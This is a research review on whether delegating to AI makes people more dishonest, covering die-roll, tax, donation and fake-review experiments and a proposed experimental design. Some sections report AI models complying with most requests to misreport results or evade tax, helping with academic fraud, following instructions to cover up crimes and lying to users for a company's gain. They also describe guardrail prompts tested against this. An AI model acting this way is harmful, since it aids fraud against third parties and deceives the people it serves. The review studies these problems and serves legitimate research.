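Köbis and colleagues had predicted that honesty would be lowest with training data and goals, which let people stay vague, but they had not expected the drop from 95% to 75% with explicit rules. Someone who tells a program to report 6 whenever the die shows 2 has stated the lie in full, so vagueness cannot explain that drop. Participants may have found it easier to cheat when the program made the false report for them, as the delegation argument implies. But they also decided only once, before seeing any rolls, whereas someone reporting in person had to look at a 2 and enter a 6, perhaps several times.

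The 15% figure for goals partly reflects how the researchers counted. Only one of the seven settings was honest, so people who set the dial at random would have appeared honest 14% of the time. But random choices cannot explain most of the cheating. Between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose the most dishonest setting, compared with the one in six expected by chance. The percentages also count someone who moved the dial one notch from "accuracy" as a cheat, just like someone who demanded ten sixes. The main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of these categories.

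### When delegation was voluntary

Participants who used the program in the first study had no choice. They could have told themselves that the researchers had set up the arrangement, and some might not have delegated the task if they had been free to refuse. Outside the laboratory, people usually decide whether to use a machine. If people use machines as an excuse, those who want to cheat should be especially eager to delegate, above all when they can give vague instructions.

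The second study, with 801 people, let participants in the three delegation conditions choose between delegating and reporting the rolls themselves. About half delegated with each method, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so when they could use training data or a goal. With each method, those who chose to delegate were about as honest as the people who had been required to delegate in the first study.

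The two studies' similar results count against selection as the main explanation. They also suggest that people did not seek out a moral excuse, although many used one once they had it. In an interview with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan said the researchers had expected people to delegate willingly so they could profit without bearing the full moral burden.

In a supplementary study, people chose an agent after seeing how various humans and machines had reported die rolls. They preferred agents with a dishonest record, much as the principals in Hamman and colleagues' experiments hired agents who were likely to be selfish. They were also more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This is one of the few direct comparisons in which people wanted more dishonesty from a machine.

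### Opacity and the choice of words

The large difference between rules and goals seems to support the idea that opaque machines make cheating easier, but it cannot establish it. As Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues point out in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, writing six rules, picking a dataset and moving a dial differ in too many ways. The dial was also the only method that described the program's behaviour in words, and "maximize profit" sounds like an acceptable goal in a paid experiment.

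Engelmann and colleagues, who include two members of the original team, kept the dial for all 788 participants and varied two other things. Some participants could preview a table of what the program would report at each setting, while others had to guess. Separately, the ends of the dial had the usual labels for some participants and "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" for others.

Previewing what the program would do made no significant difference to how much cheating participants requested. On a scale where 7 meant maximum cheating, the average setting was 4.3 with the preview table and 4.1 without it. Participants did pay attention to the table, moving the dial more than twice as often when they had it and predicting the program's reports more accurately.

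The labels had a much larger effect:

| Labels on the dial | Chose the honest setting | Chose maximum cheating | Average setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Accuracy" and "profit" | 11% | 31% | 4.8 |
| "Honesty" and "cheating" | 30% | 20% | 3.6 |

The first row reproduces the high rate of cheating that Köbis and colleagues found with goals, though it comes from an overlapping team using the same task. It also shows that most people cheated by more than a small amount. Participants with the usual labels earned an average bonus of 51p, when honesty would have paid 35p and maximum cheating 60p, so they took nearly two-thirds of the extra money available through cheating.

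People who could see exactly what the program would do cheated just as much as people who could not, so uncertainty about the machine does not seem to be what made cheating easier. This is evidence against one version of the worry about opaque generators. Being able to call cheating something else seems to have mattered more. Participants who saw the labels "accuracy" and "profit" cheated more than those who saw "honesty" and "cheating", yet reported feeling more honest. Reported guilt was low under both sets of labels.

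The dial is much simpler than a text generator, though, and opacity may have a different effect when a model can invent details. A participant who set the dial to "profit" knew roughly what kind of false report to expect.

### Instructions in ordinary language

The written instructions in the third study come closest to how people use generative models. 390 people did the die-roll task in three ways, in random order. They reported rolls themselves, wrote instructions for a human agent and wrote instructions for a chatbot. Köbis and colleagues then reminded them of their instructions and asked which numbers they had wanted each agent to report.

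Based on those answers, about 25% of the instructions were requests to cheat. GPT-4 classified 26% as dishonest from the text alone. Human raters classified 40% as dishonest, mostly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Instructions written for people and for the chatbot did not differ significantly by any of the three methods.

Some participants asked for dishonesty openly, including one who asked the agent to "please cheat for the maximum". Others only hinted at it. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes someone who told the agent to do the right thing, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

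But when people wrote their own instructions, they requested dishonesty at a rate similar to that with explicit rules, and far below the 84% to 88% who cheated with the dial. One might expect a higher rate, because a written instruction can be as vague as a dial setting, and Köbis and colleagues had grouped the two together for that reason. The difference may be partly because participants using the dial could choose a label that described what they wanted in respectable terms, while those writing instructions had to find their own words.

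If that is right, the design of a commercial tool could matter as much as the model behind it. Rytr's menu of settings and tones is closer to a dial than to an empty text box. The seller might be more comfortable choosing "review" from a menu than typing "pretend to be a customer", though none of these experiments compared the two.

The third study may have missed a small difference between human and machine agents, because each participant wrote instructions for both and some may have wanted to be consistent. Participants had also watched short videos of honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest reporting, which could have made cheating look approved and raised its overall rate. But they saw equivalent videos for all three versions of the task, so the videos are unlikely to have hidden a preference for cheating through machines.

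A small difference appeared in the fourth study, which used a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then reported their income, knowing that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. They again reported for themselves and wrote instructions for a human and a machine. The analysis covered 695 people, after the researchers removed likely bots and 257 participants whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task.

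On average, participants wanted the human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and the machine to declare 82.9%. For someone who had earned $10, that difference would lower the declared income by 21 cents and the donation by about 7 cents. Köbis and colleagues note that even a gap of two percentage points could cost a tax authority a lot of money. However, neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found a significant difference between the instructions given to the human agent and those given to the machine. Participants may have hoped for slightly more cheating from the machine without asking for it more openly.

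For written instructions, the evidence mostly suggests that people make similar requests of humans and machines. Training data and goals had larger effects, but these are harder to interpret because no participant instructed a person with a dial or a set of examples. People might have cheated just as much if they could have set a human assistant to "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues reply that machines allow a wider range of such methods than people do. That is a good reason to worry about how developers design these tools, but it does not show that people feel less responsible because the agent is a machine.

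### Who carries out a dishonest request

The difference was much clearer in what the agents did. In the die-roll task, 975 people acted as human agents. Each received four sets of instructions and could earn up to 50 cents by reporting the numbers the principal wanted, so agents who refused to cheat stood to lose money. GPT-4 received the same instructions.

Human agents and GPT-4 both followed nearly all the honest instructions. But when the principal wanted maximum cheating in the die-roll task, 42% of human agents fully complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. Köbis and colleagues later tested GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. Across all four models, compliance was about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax game.

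Differences in wording cannot explain the gap in compliance. Human agents often refused instructions meant for a machine, and GPT-4 complied with instructions meant for a person. Neither was told which kind of agent the principal had in mind.

In the tax game, though, human agents were no more likely than machines to be completely honest. Asked to declare nothing, both declared the full income 35% of the time. The difference lay in the remaining cases:

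| Response to a request to declare no income | Human agents | Machine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Declared all of it | 35% | 35% |
| Declared part of it | 39% | 4% |
| Declared none of it | 26% | 61% |

Many human agents evidently looked for a compromise between honesty and obedience, but machines seldom produced one. A principal with a human agent would have paid some tax more often than one with a machine agent, but would have evaded some tax just as often.

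The human agents in these experiments were also unusually free to disobey, because they were anonymous strangers who stood to lose at most a small bonus. An employee whose manager wants fake reviews has more to lose, and the experiments on coercion suggest that people readily follow orders from someone standing next to them. Replacing such an employee with a model might therefore increase compliance by less than these figures imply.

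### A worked example of compliance

In the die-roll task, 110 of 780 written instructions (about 14%) were requests for maximum cheating. In the tax game, 145 of 1,390 were (about 10%). To illustrate how much difference compliance can make, suppose that people delegate 1,000 tasks of each kind and make these requests equally often whether the agent is a person or a machine.

| Illustrative outcome per 1,000 delegated tasks | Die-roll task | Tax game |
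|---|---|---|
| Requests for maximum cheating | 140 | 100 |
| Carried out in full by human agents | 59 | 26 |
| Carried out in full by GPT-4 | 130 | 61 |

The number of fully dishonest outcomes more than doubles in both tasks, although the principals are exactly as honest as before. To get 130 such outcomes from human agents in the die-roll task, principals would need about 310 requests instead of 140.

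Easier delegation would add to the effect. If machines led people to delegate 3,000 tasks instead of 1,000, about 390 die-roll reports would be fully dishonest, with the same 14% of instructions asking for full dishonesty. Köbis and colleagues give both greater compliance and more frequent delegation as reasons to expect more dishonesty, even if people are no more likely to request it from machines than from humans.

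The example applies only when a machine replaces another person. If the shampoo seller would otherwise write the review herself, nobody could refuse her, so the model's compliance removes no obstacle. Its compliance matters more if she wants 500 reviews and would otherwise have to hire people to write them, because some of those people would probably refuse or write something milder than she asked for.

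### Guardrails and newer models

Since models complied so readily, the researchers wrote three short guardrail messages and tested whether each could stop them. One, based on the values that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic claim for their models, was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity. Another said that reporting die rolls inaccurately is dishonest. The third was a prohibition: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances."

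The researchers placed each message either in the system prompt, which a developer writes and the user does not see, or at the end of the user's instructions. They tested all six combinations of message and position on all four models, using requests for maximum cheating.

Of the six guardrails, the prohibition at the end of the user's instructions worked best. GPT-4, the oldest model, became mostly honest with any of the six. In the die-roll task, the three newer models still cheated in most cases unless they received that prohibition. Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained newer models more heavily to please users, but did not test this. In the tax game, where models were more cautious to begin with, any of the three messages placed after the user's instructions made most responses honest for every model except Llama.

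The best guardrail, a message at the end of the request forbidding the specific kind of cheating, is awkward to use. Rahwan told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that people who intend to cheat are unlikely to add such a message. A company could add it automatically, as the researchers did, but it would have to anticipate the kind of dishonesty, because a ban on misreporting die rolls would not prevent dishonest reviews of dog shampoo.

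These results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Tests of newer models suggest that compliance depends heavily on who made the model and what the user asks for. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests for persuasive messages on subjects such as radicalisation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost always did.

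Academic fraud is a closer parallel to everyday cheating. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 models, all of which could be used to commit fraud or help produce junk science. Claude models were the most resistant to repeated requests for fraud, while versions of xAI's Grok and early GPT models were the least. Semafor's *AI is prepared to commit science fraud, research finds* (2026) reports that Grok offered to supply a "completely fictional" paper.

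A model that refuses to help with serious crimes may still help with petty cheating. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers instructed 16 models to protect a company's profits in a scenario that involved covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half the trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the four that resisted, yet it had complied with 98% of requests for maximum cheating in the die-roll task.

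Models also differ in how dishonestly they behave without such a request. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), the share of AI agents that cheated on a task ranged from none to all, depending on the model. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that some model families lied to users much more often than others when the company deploying them stood to gain.

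None of these tests repeated the die-roll or tax requests, so they cannot show whether the newest models would still comply with 60% to 95% of them. A seller who wants a fake review may now get a refusal from one company's model and a draft from another's. If she can easily switch between them, whether she gets the review may depend more on the most compliant model than on the average one.

### What participants preferred and felt

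After trying all three versions of the task, 74% of participants in both the die-roll and the tax studies said they would rather do similar tasks themselves in future. This preference was strongest among people who had been honest, but most of those who had cheated shared it. This is surprising if people value machines mainly as a way to avoid guilt. However, their answers had no consequences for them, and people who wanted to cheat may have trusted themselves more than an agent to get the result they wanted.

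Köbis and colleagues also asked participants how they felt, including how guilty and how responsible. These measures were exploratory, and the researchers found no clear interpretation of the answers. The experiments therefore show that people cheated more when they delegated to a machine, especially by setting a goal, but they don't show that feeling less responsible was the reason.

The timing of the questions may be part of the problem. Participants answered them at the end of each study, after deciding whether to cheat. Honest participants had nothing to feel guilty about, and some of the others may have cheated because it didn't bother them, so both groups could report equally low guilt.

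## Whether weaker responsibility explains the dishonesty

People might cheat more through machines because they feel less responsible. They might instead cheat more for some other reason and feel, or say they feel, less responsible afterwards. Köbis and colleagues could not tell which from their questions about guilt and responsibility. Other researchers have measured felt responsibility when people share a decision with a machine or hand one over, though mostly in tasks that gave participants no reason to lie.

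### Handing over a hard choice

Hüholt and Szech ran two online experiments in which a total of 5,639 participants considered two real donations: $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Doing nothing for 20 seconds counted as choosing the net. The researchers paid out the donation for about one participant in ten.

Instead of choosing themselves, some participants could delegate the decision to another participant and others to "an artificial intelligence (AI)". Those who delegated would never learn which charity got the money. In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 7% to a person. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the US, the figures were 28% and 18%. The difference was not simply due to reluctance to burden a stranger, since telling participants in a further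 check that the stranger had already chosen made no difference.

The second experiment also varied whether the donation was real or hypothetical. When the donation was real, people delegated to the AI more often (30% versus 26%) but to a person less often (16% versus 21%). Hüholt and Szech conclude that an AI delegate becomes more attractive when responsibility weighs more heavily. Avoiding effort cannot explain the difference, because either delegate would have saved participants the same effort.

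After deciding, participants answered three questions about how responsible they felt, how much responsibility they wanted and whether they had a moral obligation to decide. The averages below are on a five-point scale and are calculated from the published regression. The last row also uses the delegation rates.

| | Could delegate to a person | Could delegate to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the decision | 3.97 | 4.13 |
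| Delegated it | 3.21 | 3.13 |
| Everyone | 3.83 | 3.85 |

People who delegated reported less responsibility than people who kept the decision, and the gap was wider when the delegate was an AI, mostly because people who kept the decision felt more responsible in that case. The researchers assigned the type of delegate at random, so the fairest comparison is between everyone in each group. Offering an AI led more people to delegate, but average responsibility was almost identical across the groups. These averages include hypothetical decisions, which could hide a small effect. People who delegated may already have felt less responsible. Hüholt and Szech say it is unclear whether low responsibility leads people to delegate or results from it.

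### How opacity could provide an excuse

Hüholt and Szech also asked everyone to rate AI's ability to make moral decisions, from 1 to 5. People who could delegate to a person gave an average of 2.47, whether the donation was real or hypothetical. Those who could delegate to an AI gave 2.63 when the donation was hypothetical and 2.81 when it was real. Opinions of AI should have been similar across these groups beforehand, so Hüholt and Szech infer that people raised their opinion of AI when they had a use for it.

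The AI's opacity could make this easier. Participants had no reason to think that a random stranger would choose better than they would, so handing the choice to one looked like avoiding it. They knew nothing about how the AI would choose, so they could believe that it would choose well. In the first experiment, 30 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, compared with only one of the 27 who delegated to a person. Those who delegated to a person more often admitted that they wanted to hand over responsibility. The AI was in fact a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated the strangers whom most people had declined to trust.

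The ratings rose only slightly, and even the highest average was below the middle of the scale. People gave their ratings after choosing, so they may have been justifying their choice. Participants also received equally little information about both delegates, and the experiments never varied how much participants knew about the AI, so opacity is a plausible explanation that the experiments did not test. When Engelmann and colleagues did vary opacity, cheating did not change.

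These results may be compatible, because opacity might help people pass on claims they have not checked more than it helps them tell outright lies. There is no agreed right answer to whether one child should get a net or seven should get vitamins, so people can easily imagine that an AI knows better. Nobody can believe that a program is showing better judgement when it reports a 2 as a 6. Similarly, the shampoo seller could tell herself that the model probably knows whether lavender soothes itching, but not that it knows of a customer she has invented.

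Participants in the donation experiments also had nothing to gain. They may have wanted to avoid a painful choice between children, which is a different motive from wanting to profit at someone's expense.

### Selfish decisions shared with a machine

*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reports an experiment with 399 people. Some participants chose alone between €10 each for themselves and a recipient, and €12 for themselves with €2 for the recipient. Others shared the decision with a second person or a computer, and the recipient got only €2 if both made the selfish choice. The computer chose selfishly as often as people had in earlier sessions, and participants knew this.

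Before learning the outcome, participants rated their responsibility for it from 0 to 100. Those who shared the decision with a person felt 14 points less responsible than those who decided alone. Ratings were another 2 points lower when the partner was a computer, with a margin of error from 9 points lower to 4 points higher. Sharing a decision with a computer therefore seems to reduce felt responsibility about as much as sharing it with a person.

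Yet people who felt less responsible did not feel significantly less guilty or make significantly more selfish choices. This is one of the few direct comparisons of what people felt with what they did, and it gives little support to the idea that weaker responsibility leads to worse behaviour. It is not strong evidence against the idea either, because only about 60 people made decisions in each version, and selfish choices were somewhat more common when people shared the decision. The computer was also designed to be easy to understand, so the experiment could not test the effect of an opaque one.

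Different versions of the study also describe its results differently. The conference paper *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017) reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, while the journal article of the same title (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) reports none. The choice of measure may matter. In the 2018 version, people with a computer partner felt 19 points more responsible for the earnings of the other person on their side, who then had no say in the decision.

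In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman found a clearer link between responsibility and behaviour. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% involved ChatGPT, even though this made the experiment take much longer. They gave the recipient significantly less than those who did not involve it. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it.

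People with more prosocial attitudes, who would normally give more, were more likely to involve ChatGPT than people with selfish ones. This counts against the explanation that ChatGPT did not make people selfish and may have only attracted those who already planned to give little. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that prosocial people have more guilt to avoid when they keep the money, and so more reason to spend time on an excuse. Kandul and Kirchkamp suggested something similar about people who delegate lies. But because participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, the experiment cannot measure how much involving it reduced their giving.

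People may also use a machine to excuse something they have already done. In an experiment by Dong and Bocian, some participants imagined that they had kept $8 out of $10 after consulting an AI adviser, while others imagined that a stranger had done so. Participants rated the act from −50 (very bad) to 50 (very good).

| Delphi's advice | Average judgement of oneself | Average judgement of Riley |
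|---|---|---|
| Keeping $8 is ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Keeping $8 is unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

People were more lenient towards themselves than towards Riley only when Delphi had approved of the selfish choice. They seem to have accepted the AI's advice as an excuse for themselves alone. If the advice had persuaded them that the choice was acceptable, they should have been more lenient towards Riley too, but they were harsher. However, nobody in this experiment really kept any money, and an excuse that people find afterwards may not have influenced what they did.

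### Blame from other people

People may use machines because they expect others to blame them less, regardless of how responsible they feel. Fear of punishment explained much of the delegation in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, and it could also lead people to delegate to machines.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether delegating to a machine reduces blame. In the experiment, 149 people solved picture puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was either a person or an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

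Even when the answer was wrong, participants gave a small reward on average. They gave 8.5 units if the decision-maker had made the mistake personally and 13.0 if an algorithm had made it. When the delegate was human, they gave 7.3 and 8.3, which did not differ significantly. Decision-makers therefore seemed to escape some blame by delegating to a machine but not by delegating to a person. This evidence is weak, because the machine result only just reached significance and the two gaps may not differ reliably from each other.

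Decision-makers did not take much advantage of this leniency. They were not significantly more likely to delegate to the algorithm (56%) than to a person (46%), and they delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. Observers are not always more lenient about delegation to machines. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which observers rewarded people more for delegating to a person than to a computer, and most participants preferred to delegate to a person.

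Vague requests may also reduce blame from others. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people to judge a story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts. When the user had told the system to make money by hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. Users who expect to be blamed less for a vague request have a reason to make one, even if it doesn't make them feel less responsible.

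But the user who asked only for money also had an innocent aim, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of vagueness from the effect of innocence. The seller's request to "help this listing sell" is just as vague, but her intention is dishonest if she hopes for a fake testimonial. People who knew she wanted one might blame her as much as if she had asked for it explicitly.

AI may also absorb blame for what people say to each other. Hohenstein and Jung (2020) called it a "moral crumple zone", reversing a term that originally referred to human operators who take the blame when an automated system fails. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, suggest this happens because people treat a message written with AI as weaker evidence of the sender's character. In their first experiment, participants read a text message from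 a friend about an event that had gone badly. Messages blaming the participant seemed more typical of a cold person, and apologies more typical of a warm one, when they had no AI label. A label could therefore soften the impression an unkind message makes, but it would also weaken the effect of a kind one.

Earp and colleagues found no such reduction in blame for people who publish harmful material. Their fictional blogger, Robin, got at least as much blame for spreading disinformation with a standard model as for writing it by hand. When Robin instead used a model trained on Robin's own writing, participants in Britain, the US and Singapore gave 14 to 18 points more credit for a useful post than with the standard model, but about the same blame for a harmful one. Chinese participants gave slightly more blame. Robin approved the post before it went out, whereas people who delegated in the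 puzzle experiment could not correct the algorithm's answer. This may be why observers were more forgiving of the people who delegated.

Fear of blame can explain only part of the evidence on delegation. Senders in Erat's experiment were anonymous, and the children affected by Hüholt and Szech's donations could not punish anyone. The seller hides her part in the review, so buyers can blame her only if they find out. An excuse might still matter to her before she posts the review, if she imagines having to explain herself to the marketplace or her family.

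### What mediation analysis can show

Researchers often use mediation analysis to test whether one thing affects another by way of a third. The third thing, here felt responsibility, is the mediator. The analysis divides the total effect into a part that goes through the mediator and a remainder:

total effect = direct effect + a × b.

Here a is the effect of the treatment on the mediator, and b is the change in the outcome associated with a one-point change in the mediator among people who received the same treatment.

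Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers randomly assign sellers either to write product reviews themselves or to use a generator. Of those who write their own, 15% post a fake review, compared with 27% of those who use the generator, so the total effect is 12 percentage points. The generator lowers felt responsibility by 10 points on a 100-point scale, so a is −10. Within each group, sellers who feel one point more responsible are half a percentage point less likely to post a fake review, so b is −0.5. The equation becomes

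12 = 7 + (−10 × −0.5) = 7 + 5.

The researchers would report that weaker responsibility accounts for 5 of the 12 percentage points.

Nyilasy and colleagues' lending study provides a real example, though with responsibility as the outcome rather than the mediator. When participants judged someone else's team, they gave the human 12.15 points more responsibility if the teammate was an AI system rather than a colleague. They also rated the human's relative autonomy 17.62 points higher (a), and each point of autonomy was associated with 0.30 points more responsibility (b). The indirect effect through autonomy was 5.33 (5.29 if calculated from the rounded figures), and the direct effect was 6.82.

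Random assignment lets us interpret *a* as a causal effect, but not *b*, because people weren't randomly assigned to feel more or less responsible. In the invented example, suppose half of the sellers in each group are scrupulous and half are relaxed. Suppose also that felt responsibility doesn't affect what they do, and that the generator increases fake reviews only by saving time.

| Invented sellers | Felt responsibility | Share who post a fake review |
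|---|---|---|
| Scrupulous, writing themselves | 80 | 10% |
| Relaxed, writing themselves | 60 | 20% |
| Scrupulous, using a generator | 70 | 22% |
| Relaxed, using a generator | 50 | 32% |

The generator lowers everyone's felt responsibility by 10 points and raises everyone's chance of cheating by 12 percentage points. Within each group, relaxed sellers feel 20 points less responsible and cheat 10 percentage points more often, so b is again −0.5. The analysis gives the same result as before, attributing 5 percentage points of the rise in cheating to lower responsibility, although lower responsibility contributes nothing to that rise.

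Asking sellers about responsibility after they have been dishonest can also mislead. A seller who has just posted a fake review may say she feels little responsibility because she wants to excuse herself. Asking her before she posts would prevent this, but the difference between scrupulous and relaxed sellers would remain. The link that Rose and colleagues found between ownership and responsibility has the same weakness.

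Dong and Bocian acknowledge the problem in their self-driving car experiment, where they could not conclude that the car's perceived agency caused people to be lenient towards themselves. Their published figures also do not fit the equation, with a total effect of 0.39, a direct effect of 1.21 and an indirect effect of 1.31, perhaps because the analyses used different scales. They designed the Delphi experiment partly to address the problem of cause by varying whether people could shift responsibility to the AI. This is a better approach, but they did not measure felt responsibility in that experiment, so they could not check that the advice had changed it.

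### The missing experiment

A decisive test would vary opacity and vagueness separately, measure felt responsibility, and then observe whether people deceive someone. Engelmann and colleagues came close to this, but their dial could not generate made-up details, and their labels changed both how explicit a request was and how respectable it sounded.

In a better version, participants could act as sellers who earn more if another participant buys a faulty product. A generator would draft the description. Researchers would randomly assign each seller to one of four groups:

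| | Seller must state the claims to make | Seller only sets a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Sees which claims the model added and why | Explicit and transparent | Vague and transparent |
| Sees only the finished draft | Explicit and opaque | Vague and opaque |

Sellers would know that the product was faulty, and those who set a goal would know that "make it persuasive" produces a description that hides the fault. Otherwise, some people in the vague groups would be innocent, as in Carro and Lagnado's story. Every dishonest request would produce the same false claim after the same wait, so no group would have an easier or more convincing way to lie. Each seller would then rate her responsibility and decide whether to send, correct or discard the draft.

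Researchers would measure the share of sellers in each group who sent the false claim, counting those who refused to ask for one in the total. If researchers dropped the sellers who refused, the explicit groups would contain only people willing to put a lie in writing, and the comparison would no longer be random. A fifth group writing descriptions unaided would show whether using the generator increased deception at all.

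Asking people how responsible they feel might itself make them more honest, so researchers should ask only a randomly chosen half of participants before the decision. They would also need to change felt responsibility directly, because only measuring it leaves b open to the problems above. For example, some sellers could privately complete the sentence "I am the one who decides what the buyer reads", while others completed a general sentence about honesty. If only the first sentence reduced deception, a reminder to be honest could not explain the result. Telling some sellers that buyers would learn about the generator would help researchers distinguish conscience from fear of blame.

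If the delegation argument is right, sellers in the vague or opaque groups should send more false claims and feel less responsible before they decide. The sentence about responsibility should shrink the difference. If sellers deceive more often without feeling less responsible, something else must explain the increase. They might also feel less responsible without deceiving more, as Kirchkamp and Strobel's participants may have done.

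Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deception from 15% to 27%, researchers would need about 180 people in each of two groups. To detect a rise from 15% to 20%, the part of that rise that the invented example attributed to responsibility, they would need about 900 per group.

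## From laboratory cheating to making and spreading deceptive content

In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people who cheated at die rolls and tax games took small sums from the researchers or the Red Cross, but they did not give the public anything false to read. Zoe Rahwan, who worked on the experiments, told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that participants seemed to have a moral compass, but that delegating to AI made it easier to ignore. Someone who ignores it when setting a dial for an AI might still hesitate to show strangers a fake review or a doctored video.

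### Four acts that studies often merge

A person can make deceptive content, post it, share someone else's, or hide that AI made it. Studies often count these acts together, although AI is involved differently in each.

| Act | What the shampoo seller might do | What the generator does |
|---|---|---|
| Making | Ask for a review by an invented customer | Writes the text |
| Posting | Publish the review under a false name | Nothing, unless an AI agent posts for her |
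| Passing on | Repost a stranger's fake video about a rival's shampoo | Nothing for her, though the stranger may have used one |
| Hiding | Not mention that a model wrote her text | Makes text that can pass as a person's |

Each act can occur without the others. Someone can generate a fake image and delete it, post a lie they wrote by hand, or keep quiet about using AI to write an honest thank-you letter. To show that prompting makes people more willing to deceive the public, a study would therefore have to follow them from the prompt to the decision to post.

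### The closest experiment

A search found no experiments that assign people either to prompt a model for misleading content or to write it themselves, and then measure guilt, responsibility or willingness to post. The nearest experiment is on honest writing. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) asked 379 Americans to write an essay or a short story of 200 to 250 words. Each person could earn $3 by writing alone, or a randomly chosen sum between $1.50 and $4.50 by writing with ChatGPT. ChatGPT would only polish sentences for some participants, while for others it would write a first draft that they could change by giving it feedback or editing the text themselves.

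Afterwards, participants rated how willing they were to take responsibility if critics found "deceptive content (e.g., misinformation)" in their article. Those who started from a ChatGPT draft were less willing than those who wrote alone, for both essays and stories. Those who only had their text polished did not differ significantly from those who wrote alone.

This fits the delegation argument and agrees with Rose and colleagues' finding that people feel less responsible for text they write with an assistant. But participants chose whether to use ChatGPT. Li and colleagues adjusted for age, education, confidence in writing and several other differences, yet people who accept a ready-made draft may care less about the result to begin with. The researchers' software also sent ChatGPT the topic automatically, so participants never wrote the first prompt.

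A bigger problem is that the question was about misinformation that participants had not requested and might not have noticed. A person who unknowingly submits ChatGPT's mistake can reasonably argue that the blame is shared, whereas the seller asked for an invented customer. It is also unclear what participants thought "misinformation" would mean in a short story, and no participant had to decide whether to publish something false.

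### The conscience of people who fake reviews by hand

A generator can ease people's guilt about fake reviews only if they feel guilty writing them by hand. According to the University of York's *Study reveals online fake reviewers suffer from pangs of conscience* (2023), writing fake reviews troubles some people. Researchers asked 50 people to write fake hotel reviews in a positive, negative or neutral tone. Participants had the most difficulty with negative reviews. One found it hard to be mean about hotels they had never visited, and another wondered, "Why am I badmouthing other hotels?"

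Participants also tended to avoid "I" or to write "we". The researchers interpret this as a way of coping with guilt by sharing the blame with imaginary companions. Another possible explanation is that participants wrote "we" to be convincing, since people often stay in hotels with a partner or family.

The researchers divided the work into four stages: gathering information, taking it in, drafting the review and finalising it. A generator can do most of this, including the drafting, which requires the writer to imagine a bad night in a real hotel. If the discomfort arises mainly during drafting, using a generator could spare people much of it, even if they would later accept just as much responsibility. Nobody in the York study used a generator, so the study cannot show whether this happens.

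People may also feel more or less guilt in ordinary life than they did in the study. Participants wrote fakes because researchers had asked them to, so they could hold the researchers responsible, whereas the seller has no one else to blame. But she wants to praise her own product, and participants found praise easier to fake than criticism. She may feel so little guilt about a five-star review she writes by hand that using a generator could hardly reduce it.

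### AI use and moral standards at work

Using AI might make people more willing to deceive by changing what they regard as wrong, without changing how responsible they feel. Zhao, He and Guan (2026) tested this idea in two experiments and a three-wave survey of Chinese and American employees, reported in *The ethical costs of artificial intelligence*. They argue that using AI at work makes people more inclined to moral relativism, the belief that right and wrong depend on circumstances or point of view. Relativism then leads them to break workplace norms more often and judge other people's misconduct more leniently. The effects were strongest among employees for whom being a moral person was less central to their self-image.

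Lu, Zhao and Zheng (2026), in *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship*, describe one of the experiments, in which employees who used generative AI for a business-consulting task afterwards reported more moral relativism than employees who did the task alone. By their account, the link from relativism to misconduct comes from the survey, which questioned people on three occasions. This helps establish which answer came first, but not whether one caused the other. Employees under heavy pressure, for instance, might use more AI and also break more rules.

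The leniency towards others suggests that people's standards had really changed, since those who only want an excuse may excuse only themselves, as participants did in Dong and Bocian's AI adviser experiment. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a reminder that "you are responsible for this text" might have little effect on someone who accepts responsibility but no longer sees much wrong with the text.

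This research offers only indirect evidence about fake reviews, because the consulting task was legitimate and workplace deviance includes many kinds of misconduct that deceive nobody. *Beyond Efficiency*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, reports four further studies in which managers who supervised mixed teams of people and AI became more relativist and behaved less ethically. The two papers share two authors, He and Zhao, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

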